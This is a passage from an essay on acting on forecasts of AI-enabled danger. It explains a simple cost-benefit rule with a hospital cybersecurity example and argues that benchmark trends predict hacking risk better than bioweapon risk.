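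Earlier warnings will produce more false alarms, but many of them would be cheap. Let p be the chance that the danger arrives in the forecast period, C the cost of preparing and B the loss that preparing would prevent. Preparing pays if

p × B > C.

Suppose a hospital can spend $50,000 on a weekend of overdue updates, which would prevent a $1 million loss if the forecast attack comes. The updates save money on average whenever p, the probability that the attack comes, is above 5%. At 20%, four out of five such warnings would be false alarms, but the hospital would still spend only $250,000 on average for each $1 million it saved. The updates would also stop some ordinary attacks, so the money spent on false alarms wouldn't be completely wasted.

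Expensive measures, such as shutting down a laboratory's online ordering system or keeping a night shift on standby for months, need a much higher probability of danger to justify them. Staff may also ignore a warning after several false alarms. Cheap, general preparations should therefore start when the forecast is made, while expensive ones should wait for a finding about a particular model.

Forecasts are probably more useful for hacking than for biology. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between how well AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. An attack on a browser either works or fails, so benchmark trends measure something close to the real danger. Making a biological weapon takes months of laboratory work that no set of exam questions can measure,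 so rising scores could trigger a warning long before a novice could make one.
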